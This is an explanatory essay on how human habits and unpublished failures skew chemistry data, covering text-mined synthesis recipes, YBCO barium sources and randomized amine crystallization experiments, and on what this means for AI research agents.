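# Human Habits and Missing Failures in Scientific Data, and the Limits They Set on AI Research Agents

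## How experiments become training data for AI research agents

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that proposes ideas, runs experiments or code, and acts on the results with little human help. Some agents direct laboratory robots, but most write and run programs. Much of the information they use comes from published papers and from databases that software has compiled from those papers. These sources are an uneven sample of what nature allows, because scientists choose most experiments by habit and precedent and publish few of those that fail. Anthropogenic bias is the usual name for this kind of skew in a dataset, which comes from how people chose and reported experiments rather than from how nature behaves.

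The terms for the machines are less settled. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes agentic systems, which carry out multi-step computational research, from self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse physical experiments within a set domain. A self-driving laboratory need not contain a language model, but it can still inherit chemists' habits through the people who set it up.

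Automated alignment research uses AI research agents to find ways of making AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine agents a problem in model training and let them propose methods, test them and post findings to a shared forum. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect people to set the targets and broad directions of such work at first, and agents to take over more of that later. The literature behind these agents consists of machine-learning papers, while most of the evidence on scientists' habits comes from chemistry, so how far that evidence applies to machine learning is an open question.

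### From the bench to the database

Chemists grow vanadium borate crystals in hot, pressurized water containing an organic molecule called an amine. To make a new one, they must choose an amine, the quantities and a pH. An earlier paper reports success at pH 8, so they use pH 8 again. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) reviewed their own laboratory's records of 557 such reactions and found that almost all had been run at pH 8.

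The result goes into a notebook, but the record has gaps. Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, two of the chemists behind that work, admit in *Rolling the dice again* that chemists observe less than they should and write down less than they observe. Most notebooks then stay on the shelf. *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist* recounts that this group could study its own failures only because undergraduates typed in fifteen years' worth of old ones.

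Publication is the next filter, and a strict one in this field. A reaction counts as a success only if it yields a crystal large and regular enough for X-rays to reveal its structure, which publishers then require the authors to deposit in a public database. The database therefore omits reactions that produced only a powder. It also omits a chemist's earlier attempts at a recipe that eventually worked, since one success is enough for a paper.

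Software then has to read the paper. Between 2016 and 2019, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built a large collection of text-mined recipes, which are synthesis procedures that a program extracts from published papers. Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, describe the five steps: obtain the full text, find the paragraph on synthesis, work out which compounds are ingredients and which is the product, list the operations, and put the results into a standard format with a balanced chemical equation. The team started from 4.2 million papers and found 53,538 paragraphs on solid-state synthesis (heating mixed powders), of which 15,144, or 28%, gave a balanced equation. The losses were partly due to the papers themselves. In a random check of 100 paragraphs, 30 lacked a full list of ingredients and products, so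 even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction. Sun and David suspect the losses are also uneven, because the equation-balancing step may miss some of the cleverer routes, those that depend on an extra chemical species.

### Choice bias and reporting bias

Choice bias arises before an experiment, when people pick some conditions far more often than others. Reporting bias arises afterward, when they record or publish successes more often than failures. The two biases harm a model in different ways, and fixing one does not fix the other, so it is a mistake to treat them as one problem, as discussions of "biased data" often do.

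Suppose a laboratory runs 90 reactions at pH 8 and 10 at other values. In both groups 40% succeed. Each success becomes a paper, and no failure does. A reader of the literature finds 36 papers at pH 8 and 4 elsewhere, and will naturally conclude that pH 8 works better. It does not. The number of papers is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and the reader sees only the product. Very different histories leave the same record:

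| Attempts at pH 8 | Success rate at pH 8 | Attempts elsewhere | Success rate elsewhere | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40% | 10 | 40% | 36 and 4 |
| 50 | 72% | 50 | 8% | 36 and 4 |
| 360 | 10% | 5 | 80% | 36 and 4 |

In the first row, pH makes no difference. In the second, pH 8 is nine times better than the alternatives, and in the third it is eight times worse. No analysis of the 40 papers can distinguish these three cases.

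If reporting bias alone is removed, the laboratory publishes all 100 reactions. A reader can then calculate a success rate of 40% both at pH 8 (36 of 90) and at all other pH values combined (4 of 10). But the second figure rests on only ten reactions, with perhaps one or two at each pH. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%, compared with about 30% to 50% at pH 8. Choice bias leaves so little data away from pH 8 that a model's predictions over most of the range are guesses.

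If choice bias is removed instead, the laboratory runs 50 reactions in each group but still publishes only successes, so the reader sees 20 papers from each group. The false preference for pH 8 is gone, but the reader still doesn't know the success rate, which could be 40% or 4%. Schrier and Norquist make the related point that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed cannot predict under which conditions reactions will fail.

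Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that researchers were right to share what worked and leave out the rest when finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it. Lee argues that language models have made failed attempts easy to find, so they are now worth publishing.

### Four routes into an agent

The first route is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Scientific papers make up a fair share of that collection. For the open model that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents, academic PDFs supplied 805 billion tokens (word fragments), or 13.6% of the main training mix. If the text mentions pH 8 nine times as often as another pH, a model trained on it will tend to predict pH 8. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, add that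 papers also leave out practical laboratory knowledge, such as which published protocols need unwritten adjustments. It is less clear how much optimism about experiments a model absorbs this way. Lee argues that models inherit the literature's excess of successes and proposes testing this by having them predict the outcomes of several hundred completed clinical trials, but reports no results. Much of an agent's usefulness also comes from pretraining. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) notes that a language model's prior knowledge helps in choosing experiments where the literature covers the chemistry, and that dedicated optimisation algorithms are often preferable where it does not.

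The second route is retrieval, since most agents search for papers while they work. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, four "librarian" agents write a survey of earlier methods before any experiment starts, and each research agent then runs a new web search before every proposal. The agents studied in Tang and Yang (2026), *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, began with five papers each, and most could look up more. Samples this small can exaggerate a skew in the literature. An agent that draws five papers at random from the 40 in the pH example will see only pH 8 about 57% of the time. Bisht and colleagues also point out that no search can return a failure that nobody published.

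Agents also prefer some papers to others, which may make things worse. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend one paper out of ten, then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between high- and low-prestige papers while leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39% of cases. The experiment tested how models choose among papers they are given, not how they search for them, and there is also contrary evidence. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 analysis of preprints, found that authors who use language models cite more books and more recent, less-cited work than other authors do. However, these are people using an assistant, and they can ignore its suggestions.

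The human record also influences agents in a third way, when people set the search space and the objective. If an engineer reads the 40 papers and lets a robot vary the pH only between 7 and 9, no algorithm will discover that pH 11 works, even one never trained on chemistry. Self-driving laboratories "remain dependent on controlled search spaces", according to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026). The objective matters as much. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid battery electrolytes. Software can propose materials to fit almost any target property, but a person has to decide whether to ask for conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture. Before their alignment agents began work, Chen and colleagues likewise chose the ten kinds of misbehaviour and the benchmarks that score them.

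The last route is post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model towards answers rated highly by people who have read the same literature. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in place of individual raters. They trained one model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, then used its predictions as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. They paired papers from the same field and year, which stops large fields from dominating small ones, but within a field the reward still favours whatever the community already likes to cite.

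Ordinary ratings are harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on output diversity, cites evidence that raters prefer text to which an untuned model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. This preference would narrow a model's suggestions even if the scientific record were perfectly balanced. Post-training can therefore carry the record's imbalances into a model and also narrow its search independently, and comparing a tuned model's ideas with scientists' ideas cannot separate the two effects.

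*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to quantify how these effects compound. It starts with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that hold up. (A null result is a finding of no effect, no difference or no relationship.) For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The paper then assumes that retrieval, text generation and automated review favour positive findings by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18. Chauhan offers these round figures, based loosely on related research, as first-order estimates, so their product illustrates how modest biases could compound but doesn't measure any working agent. The null result gap also doesn't capture the problem in the pH example, where the reader is misled even though all 40 published recipes work and the gap is therefore zero.

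### Exploration collapse

Exploration collapse happens when a search concentrates on a few familiar options and leaves other feasible ones untried. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results.

One measure is the spread of ideas. A text-embedding model turns each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Tang and Yang take the average cosine distance over all pairs of ideas in a research area. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so two ideas whose vectors point the same way score 0. They also measure how far each idea lies from the average of the papers the agent started from, since ideas can differ from one another and still stay close to their sources. Bisht and colleagues use the Vendi score, which converts similarities into an effective number of distinct ideas, so ten copies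 of one hypothesis count as 1 and ten wholly dissimilar hypotheses count as 10.

Another measure is entropy over categories. Wen and colleagues had a model sort every idea into one of eleven families of method and computed the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of ideas in each family. Entropy is zero when all agents pursue one family and highest when they divide evenly among the families. The laboratory with 90 reactions at pH 8 and 10 elsewhere, treated as two categories, has an entropy of 0.47 bits out of a possible 1. The result depends on how the categories are drawn, because an agent that tries twenty unlike things within one family gets the same score as an agent that tries only one.

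Physical experiments allow a more direct measure called coverage, which is how much of the feasible range of conditions the experiments reach. Jia and colleagues assess it by the average distance from each reaction to its nearest neighbours in the dataset, which is small when experiments cluster. Coverage comes closest to the definition of collapse because it accounts for feasible options that nobody tried. It also requires the most information, since someone has to know which options were feasible.

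### When habit is reasonable

None of these measures can show that a narrow search is a bad one, because habits carry knowledge. A chemist who sticks to familiar conditions is often avoiding a reagent that costs too much or a mixture that might explode. Even Jia and colleagues, who recommend random experiments, would first rule out whatever is impossible, unsafe or unaffordable. *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist* acknowledges that following the crowd is a useful rule when the risks are high and the payoff uncertain. Sometimes the popular choice is also a good one. Protein crystallographers often use an additive called polyethylene glycol, which appears in 36% of the entries in the main protein database. Jia and colleagues put its true success rate at 59%, and it works for many proteins that other additives cannot crystallise, so if anything crystallographers use it too little.

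To test whether the record causes narrow search, researchers have to change the record while holding the model, its post-training and its objective fixed, because any of these can narrow a search even if the record does not. Finding out whether narrow search leads to missed discoveries takes experiments on the neglected options, like those Jia and colleagues ran when they compared random vanadium borate reactions with their laboratory's usual ones.

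The answer to the second question is not obviously yes. Chen and colleagues found that the diversity of their alignment agents' ideas, measured by entropy, did not correlate with how well the agents performed. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had experts compare AI research proposals with human papers without knowing which was which. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst in these comparisons. However, the experts' tastes were formed by the same literature, and they were judging plans for experiments nobody had run. Still, scientists may have overlooked an idea that is missing from the record, or they may have had good reason to leave it alone, and an agent cannot tell which from its absence alone.

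## What chemists tried: audits of published recipes

The most direct way to study chemists' habits is to count what they published. Sun and David did this for the text-mined recipes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Wenhao Sun had helped collect as a postdoc. Their audit covers 31,782 recipes for solid-state synthesis and 35,675 for synthesis in solution. They concluded that models trained on these recipes capture how chemists think about making materials, but offer little new guidance on the best way to make a given material. Much of the evidence supports this conclusion, although some of the gaps they found come from the text-mining software and not from chemists.

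### How the software extracted the recipes

The Berkeley team got permission from seven publishers to download full papers. They kept only web-format papers published after 2000, because older ones were mostly scanned pages that were hard to parse.

Software has trouble identifying a compound's role in a recipe. Titanium dioxide is the product in some papers and an ingredient in others, and zirconium oxide may be an ingredient or the material of the grinding balls. The program therefore replaced every compound with the same placeholder, and a neural network predicted each compound's role from the surrounding words. The network was trained on 834 paragraphs that chemists had labelled by hand. Another model grouped words such as "fired", "baked" and "calcined" into a single heating step and attached the temperatures and times.

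Even the 28% of solid-state paragraphs that yielded a balanced equation contained errors. Sun and David report an F1 score of 93% for the compounds alone and 51% for the complete recipe. This score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the software found. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that over 92% of the solid-state records and 98% of the solution records lack essential details such as heating temperature, duration or mixing medium. Neither result distinguishes details the software missed from those chemists never wrote down. Some details never reach any paper. For example, one chemist told Sun that oxynitrides can be easier to make in winter than in summer.

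Researchers still train models on this collection. In *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025) started from a version with 33,343 solid-state recipes. Removing ambiguous and inconsistent entries left 18,804, of which only 9,255 were unique.

### Which materials the recipes cover

The 31,782 solid-state recipes cover only 4,855 chemical systems. A chemical system is a set of elements, such as lithium, cobalt and oxygen, in any proportions. About 36% of these systems account for 80% of the solid-state recipes. The solution recipes are more concentrated. They cover 2,361 systems, of which 170 (7%) account for 80% of the recipes and two account for a fifth. The most common systems in both collections are oxides used in batteries and catalysts.

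Oxides make up 91.5% of the text-mined recipes. To see what was missing, Sun and David checked the recipes against databases of known compounds that combine two metals with oxygen, sulfur or nitrogen.

| Compound type | Metal pairs with a known compound | Share of all possible pairs | Known pairs with a text-mined recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxides | 785 | 76% | 454 (58%) |
| Sulfides | 532 | 51% | 72 (14%) |
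| Nitrides | 296 | 29% | 19 (6%) |

All 532 sulfide systems contain known compounds, including the 460 with no recipe, so the last column does not show which systems chemists neglected. Sun and David attribute the missing nitride recipes mostly to the cut-off date, because chemists explored much of that field before 2000. They do not know why sulfide recipes are so scarce, though the cut-off and the software may both contribute. Someone could check by tracing a sample of the 460 systems to the original papers by hand and noting where each recipe dropped out, but Sun and David do not report doing this.

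Sun and David give an example of a whole type of reaction that is missing from the solid-state collection. In a metathesis reaction, two compounds exchange ions, which is useful when ordinary oxides have little energy to release. One of the more reliable ways to grow crystals of PtCoO₂, an oxide that conducts electricity better than metallic gold, is to react LiCoO₂ with platinum chloride in this way and wash out the leftover lithium chloride with water. The PtCoO₂ work they cite dates from 1997, so the cut-off would have excluded it anyway, but the cut-off is unlikely to explain the absence of every other metathesis reaction.

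The third column of the table comes closer to measuring what chemists have explored, but it is harder to interpret. About half of the possible metal pairs have no known sulfide. Perhaps nobody tried to make one, or people tried and did not publish their failures, or no such compound exists. An audit cannot distinguish these cases because the success rate of unrecorded experiments is unknown. Failure is a realistic possibility. Sun and David cite a project that attempted 24 new sulfides and selenides. None of the sulfides formed, although calculations had predicted that 14 of the 24 compounds would be stable.

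Some of these gaps are easier for an AI research agent to fill than others. Sun and David argue that newer language models will extract recipes faster without making them more varied. That is true of reactions nobody published, but a model that can read scanned pages could recover many of the older nitride recipes, and an agent that reads papers directly does not need a balanced equation to learn from them.

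### Barium carbonate and the superconductor YBCO

Even when a material has many recipes, they tend to be alike. YBCO is an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper that stays superconducting above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. Since 1987 laboratories have made it many thousands of times, usually by grinding together yttrium oxide, copper oxide and barium carbonate, pressing the powder into pellets and baking them at about 950 °C for more than 12 hours. The reaction is often incomplete even then, so the chemist has to regrind the pellets and bake them again.

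The text-mined collection has 237 recipes for YBCO and related compounds. Sun and David say that 80% of them use barium carbonate, while Miura, Bartel and colleagues (2020), in *Observing and modeling the sequential pairwise reactions that drive solid-state ceramic synthesis*, count 176, or 74%. Only eight use barium peroxide. Heating times vary much more than the choice of barium source, with an average of 54 hours and a spread of 81 hours, and there is no sign of agreement on the best time or temperature.

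Miura and colleagues, a team that included Sun, heated both mixtures at 30 °C a minute while taking X-ray measurements. At 940 °C the carbonate mixture had barely reacted. The peroxide mixture turned into superconducting YBCO in about 30 minutes (Sun and David later give 25), roughly as fast as the furnace could heat it.

Comparing half an hour with 12 hours somewhat overstates the peroxide's speed advantage. The half hour leaves out three hours of milling beforehand and nearly two hours of slow cooling, during which the material takes up oxygen from the air. The samples were also tiny, in tubes 0.3 mm across. In a fairer comparison, from a 2001 article about a teaching laboratory, changing to peroxide cut the procedure from 12 hours with regrinding to 4 hours in one step.

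Chemists told Sun they avoid the peroxide because it is not very stable in air. Over time, about 5% of it turns into barium carbonate, which makes it difficult to weigh out the right amount of barium for YBCO's 1:2:3 ratio of yttrium, barium and copper.

The arithmetic suggests this is a small problem. The carbonate that forms still contains barium, but less per gram, because a mole of barium carbonate weighs 197 grams and a mole of barium peroxide 169. If 5% of the peroxide has turned into carbonate, a chemist who ignores the change adds about 0.8% too little barium. The purity of commercial peroxide is a bigger concern. Miura and colleagues used peroxide sold as more than 80% pure, while their carbonate was more than 99.9% pure. If the impurities contained no barium, the shortfall could approach 20%. A chemist can correct for this by measuring the barium content of each batch, which takes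 extra work.

The chemists' reason justifies careful weighing, and it may justify the carbonate for someone who needs a very precise composition and can run a furnace for days. But it does not seem strong enough to explain why only eight of 237 recipes use the peroxide. Sun and David think that chemists mostly copy published recipes instead of looking for better ones. The history fits this, since Miura and colleagues cite a peroxide recipe from 1987. A group at Princeton has also long used barium nitrate in place of the carbonate, and few others have followed.

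Still, the counts do not prove copying, because a recipe lists a chemist's ingredients but not the reasons for choosing them. They also do not give a success rate for the peroxide, because all eight recipes are published successes.

### What models of temperature and time predict

Sun and David describe models that learned from these recipes to predict how hot and how long to heat a mixture. In one set of models, half of the temperature predictions fell within 100 °C of the published value. The models accounted for 50–60% of the variation in temperature and about 30% of the variation in the logarithm of heating time. The average melting point of the ingredients was the most useful input for predicting temperature.

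This could have a physical cause, since solids that melt at higher temperatures often need more heat to react. But chemists also have an old rule of thumb, Tammann's rule, which sets the reaction temperature at some fraction of the melting point. If they use it to choose their temperatures, a model trained on their papers will reproduce the rule whether or not it is a good one. Heating times have a similar problem. Chemists often leave a reaction in the oven overnight or for 24 hours, so a model that predicts these times may have mostly learned chemists' work schedules.

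Finding out whether the models have learned physics or habits takes experiments at temperatures that nobody adjusted to get a good result, because either kind of model could do well on more published recipes. Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, used the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, to heat all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 common ingredients. They held each pair for an hour at about two-thirds of the lowest temperature at which either ingredient melted, decomposed or otherwise changed. Of the 1,000 pairs they could analyse, only 25% formed a product containing both ingredients. Leaving out the 307 pairs without a calculated driving force to react raises the figure only to 30%.

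Tammann's rule therefore usually gives a temperature that is too low, at least for an hour of heating. Chemists start near that temperature and adjust it until the reaction works. Published temperatures reflect both the rule and these adjustments, so a model trained on them learns to predict temperatures that were high enough, but not necessarily the lowest that would work or the best.

Published temperatures still contain useful chemistry. Walters and colleagues combined the robot's results with 866 trials from the text-mined literature to predict the temperature at which each reaction begins. They treated the temperature in each trial as a limit rather than as the right answer. If a pair reacted at 900 °C, the reaction must begin at or below 900 °C, and if it did not react at 500 °C, the reaction must begin above that. On 26 reactions whose starting temperatures other experiments had measured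 directly, the model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule. With the robot's data alone, the error was 180 °C. With only 26 test reactions, the model's advantage over the rule is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 81 °C.

The same problem affects models that predict ingredients. Sun and David describe one that matched the published ingredients for 82% of its test materials when allowed up to five suggestions. That is impressive as a prediction of what chemists do, but a model that suggested only barium peroxide as the barium source for YBCO would be wrong by this measure for 229 of the 237 recipes.

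### Learning from unusual recipes

The most valuable recipes in the collection were ones that would barely affect a statistical model. Sun had learned from experimentalists that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 attempts. Experimentalists usually start with common ingredients and round numbers, and stop once the product is pure. A recipe that heats ordinary oxides at 900 °C for 12 hours therefore probably worked early. One that specifies 835 °C for 3.75 hours, or an unusual ingredient, probably came after several failures that the paper leaves out.

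Sun searched for such oddities among quaternary oxides, here meaning compounds of oxygen with three other elements. Chemists usually make these by heating a mixture of three simple oxides or carbonates, but some had started with a compound that already contained two of the three elements. Sun checked the original papers and found the reason in one on Sr₂FeMoO₆. When the researchers heated the strontium, iron and molybdenum ingredients together, strontium and molybdenum formed a stable compound, SrMoO₄, and the product was never pure. They solved the problem by making a strontium–iron oxide first and then adding the molybdenum.

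Calculated energies from a public database explained why. Forming SrMoO₄ uses up 93% of the energy available from the whole reaction, leaving very little to drive the last step, whereas forming the strontium–iron oxide uses only about a quarter. Sun and colleagues proposed a general mechanism in which reactions happen between two ingredients at a time, because grains of powder react where they touch and three different grains can meet only at a point. The pair with the most energy to release usually reacts first, so a chemist should choose ingredients that save most of the energy for the final step. About twenty recipes in the collection fit this strategy.

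In the YBCO experiment, barium peroxide and copper oxide reacted first, as the calculations predicted, while the yttrium oxide stayed inert. Energy did not explain the reaction's speed, because about two-thirds of it had been used up before the yttrium oxide took part. The reaction was fast because the barium–copper products melt together at about 890 °C, and the liquid quickly carries barium and copper into the yttrium oxide. Miura and colleagues acknowledge that such fast routes remain hard to predict.

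Sun and collaborators then tested the strategy in a robotic laboratory at Samsung. They ran 224 reactions to make 35 quaternary oxides of the kinds used in batteries, comparing the usual ingredients with those that the energy calculations favoured. The new ingredients gave a clearly purer product for 15 materials, including six that the usual ingredients failed to make. The usual ingredients did better for four, and the other 16 were about even, including three that neither method produced. Each reaction had only eight hours, with no regrinding, so the usual ingredients might have done as well with a second round of heating. The US Department of Energy's *New Approach to Materials Synthesis* (2025) overstates the result by reporting that the new ingredients gave higher purity for 32 of the 35 materials, because 32 is the number that they produced at all.

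This is still a good result for an idea that came from a handful of odd recipes. Some of the successful ingredients, such as LiPO₃ and LiBO₂, appear nowhere in the text-mined collection, so a model that can only rank ingredients it has seen would never suggest them. However, Sun and David report that the energy rule does not reliably predict which reaction comes first in sulfides or in mixtures of metals. The rule may work best on oxides because it was derived from a collection made up almost entirely of oxides.

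Sun and David doubted in 2024 that machine learning could have made this discovery. Chemists usually explain such choices deep in the results section, which the software did not extract, and few people would have thought to give a model the relevant energy comparisons. These objections apply less to current research agents, which can read whole papers and look up energies. But the agents would still have to look for the rare recipes and ask why someone had gone to so much trouble.

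### Popular reactions in drug discovery

Medicinal chemists also rely on a small number of reactions. Chemistry World describes a 2014 analysis in which two reactions made up more than half of all those used to discover and develop drugs. These were amide formation, which joins an acid to an amine, and the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which uses palladium to join two carbon atoms. A review called *Direct‐to‐Biology* found a similar reliance on a few reactions in projects that test new compounds for biological activity with little or no purification. Amide formation was the dominant reaction in 50% of these projects, and a reaction between azides and alkynes was dominant in another 20%.

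These figures could partly reflect which projects get published. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules* avoids most of that problem because it uses the drug company Roche's own screening experiments. The dataset has 66,000 reactions of 42 types. Two palladium-catalysed couplings, Buchwald–Hartwig with 20,000 and Suzuki–Miyaura with 11,000, account for 47% of them. These counts are an imperfect measure of popularity because chemists screen conditions most heavily for reactions that are useful but unreliable, which may be why amide formation is not among the top two.

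Medicinal chemists have better reasons for their habits than YBCO makers seem to have for theirs. According to Chemistry World, the popular reactions are robust and tolerate the basic nitrogen atoms found in almost every biologically active compound. It also helps if the reagents are available off the shelf and do not catch fire in air. Availability limits the choice of starting materials too. Boström, Brown and colleagues (2018) found in *Expanding the medicinal chemistry synthetic toolbox* that a small number of reactions and a small number of commercially available building blocks dominate drug discovery. An agent that orders its chemicals from the same catalogues will face the same restriction, regardless of what it has read.

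Chemists may have good reason to use amide formation as often as they do, or they may be overlooking reactions that would work just as well. Usage figures cannot show which is true. Jia and colleagues found a similar skew in the amines that chemists use to grow metal oxide crystals, and they ran new experiments to test whether the popular amines worked better.

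## Randomized reactions compared with reactions chosen by chemists

According to *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, Jia and colleagues began the project after noticing, while building models to propose new syntheses, that their training data clustered around a few recipes. They then ran 548 reactions under randomly drawn conditions and compared models trained on these reactions with models trained on their students' own choices. The results are good evidence that popular amines are not much better than unpopular ones. The evidence that random reactions make better training data is weaker than the paper's main figures suggest.

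### Which amines chemists use

In these materials the amine becomes part of the crystal and influences its structure, so chemists looking for new structures have reason to try many amines. The Cambridge Structural Database, where chemists deposit their crystal structures, contains 415 amines in this family of metal oxides. The 70 most common (17%) appear in 3,947 of 5,010 structures (79%), and the other 345 appear in the remaining 1,063. The paper's methods section gives a lower total of 4,152 structures, possibly because the 5,010 figure counts structures with two amines twice.

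The counts roughly follow a power law, as expected if each published success made other chemists more likely to pick the same amine. They could also be this lopsided if a few amines worked much better than the rest. Jia and colleagues therefore tried to rule out every explanation except human habit. Chemists have run reactions of this type for over 50 years, and none of the choices posed a technical difficulty. To rule out availability, the researchers picked 55 amines that major suppliers sell in 5-gram quantities. Of these, 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups.

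Availability may still explain part of the skew toward popular amines. Some of the 345 unpopular amines may be unpopular because nobody sells them, and the experiment left out any such amines. The prices also date from November 2018, but chemists had been depositing structures for decades before then. The experiment can show whether popular amines work better than other amines on sale today, but not how much of the skew came from habit.

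### How the researchers drew the random reactions

The researchers generated ten reactions for each amine by drawing a pH and an amount of amine at random. They drew the pH from a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises linearly from zero at pH 1 to a peak at pH 8, then falls linearly to zero at pH 8.49, and rounded each pH to a whole number. They drew the amount of amine from a second triangular distribution, from 0.5 to 10 millimoles with a peak at 5. They set the upper limits because amines do not pick up protons in basic solution and larger amounts might not dissolve. They set the peaks at the values chemists already used.

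This recipe puts about 19% of the reactions at pH 8, 42% at pH 6 or 7, and 39% at pH 5 or below. Every reaction used the same quantities of boric acid, vanadium salt and water, and ran for 24 hours at 90 °C.

Students scored the products from 1 (no solid) to 4 (single crystals larger than about 0.01 mm) without knowing which amines were popular. Only a 4 counted as a success.

### Whether popular amines worked better

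At least one of the ten reactions succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). If popularity made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the less popular amines would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Among the individual reactions, each of the four scores was about equally common in both groups.

The experiment tested so few amines that it could easily have missed a modest difference. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the popular amines to about 34 points in favour of the others. At least in this system, this still rules out the idea that popular amines dominate the database because they are far more likely to crystallise. But Jia and colleagues measured popularity across all amine-templated metal oxides and success only in vanadium borates, so an amine could have become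 popular because it works well with other metals.

The results for pH support the paper's argument less well. According to its summary, the popularity of reaction conditions does not correlate with success. But the main text reports that reactions at higher pH were more likely to succeed, other things being equal, and pH 8, the chemists' usual choice, was the highest value in the experiment. The students who kept using pH 8 therefore made a good choice for getting a crystal from the next reaction, but they learned almost nothing about lower pH values, where the random reactions showed that crystals can also form.

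### Training models on the two sets

Jia and colleagues next compared the two sets of reactions as training data. Both sets included failures, which the group had shown in 2016 to be valuable, so the comparison concerns choice bias, not reporting bias. They kept only reactions involving the 37 amines found in both sets, which left 467 reactions chosen by chemists and 370 random ones. For the test, students ran 110 new random reactions, ten for each of 11 amines that appeared in neither training set. Of these, 41 succeeded.

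The researchers tried several standard classifiers and reported the one that did best for each training set. Both times it was k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the outcome of a reaction from the k most similar reactions in the training data. The best value of k was 2 for the chemists' reactions and 5 for the random ones. The model trained on random reactions had an accuracy of 79% and an AUC of 0.80, compared with 69% and 0.64 for the model trained on chemists' choices. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly picked success above a randomly picked failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The largest difference was in recall, the share of actual successes that a model predicts. The model trained on random reactions identified 35 of the 41 successes (85%), and the model trained on chemists' choices identified 19 (46%).

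According to the paper by Jia and colleagues, the two models disagreed about 23 of the 110 reactions, and each time the random-data model predicted success and the human-data model predicted failure. The random-data model was right in 16 of these cases and wrong in 7, which would put it nine correct predictions ahead. But in the supplementary tables it leads by 11, with 87 correct predictions against 76. The tables also show that it found 16 more successes than the human-data model but wrongly predicted success only five more times, not seven. Either the text has a small counting error or the human-data model sometimes predicted success when the random-data model predicted failure.

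In a test this small, two reactions can decide whether the difference between the models is significant at the usual 0.05 level. McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same cases, gives a p-value of about 0.03 if one model alone was right on 16 reactions and the other alone on 5, but about 0.09 if the split was 16 to 7. Both p-values overstate the evidence because the test assumes that the reactions are independent, and ten reactions that share an amine are related.

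A bigger problem is how much the result depends on the classifier. These are the results for all seven that Jia and colleagues tabulate using the full set of features:

| Classifier | Correct of 110, chemists' data | Correct of 110, random data | Successes found of 41, chemists' data | Successes found of 41, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 76 | 78 | 19 | 19 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 56 | 87 | 20 | 35 |
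| Logistic regression | 48 | 65 | 13 | 31 |
| Random forest | 56 | 67 | 18 | 26 |
| Naive Bayes | 69 | 63 | 15 | 25 |
| Support vector machine | 58 | 54 | 14 | 21 |
| Decision tree | 55 | 52 | 31 | 21 |

Three of the seven models were more accurate when trained on the chemists' data. Most of the models, whichever data they were trained on, did worse than a rule that always predicts failure, which would be right 69 times. With k = 2 for both training sets, the model trained on random data predicted only two more reactions correctly than the one trained on the chemists' data, and it identified no more successes. With k = 5 for both, it predicted 31 more correctly.

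The researchers also picked the best classifiers by their scores on the test reactions, which tends to overstate how well those classifiers perform. The random data probably helped, since it gave a higher AUC with six of the seven classifiers. But the size of the advantage is very uncertain, and 10 points is one of several estimates the experiment could have produced.

Jia and colleagues describe the human-data model as pessimistic and suggest that this reflects chemists' aversion to losses. But that model used k = 2, and at that setting the table shows slightly fewer predictions of success with the random data (29) than with the chemists' data (31). At k = 5 the numbers were 52 and 53. So the pessimism came from the setting and not from the chemists, probably because a model with two neighbours treats a split vote as a failure. At k = 5, the predictions of success were more accurate with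 the random data, where 35 of 52 were correct, than with the chemists' data, where 20 of 53 were correct, about what guessing would achieve.

Rankings of the features by how well they predicted the outcome are better evidence that the chemists' habits hid useful information. The pH was in the top five for the random reactions but not in the top 20 for the chemists' reactions, nearly all of which had the same pH.

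### The 100 follow-up reactions

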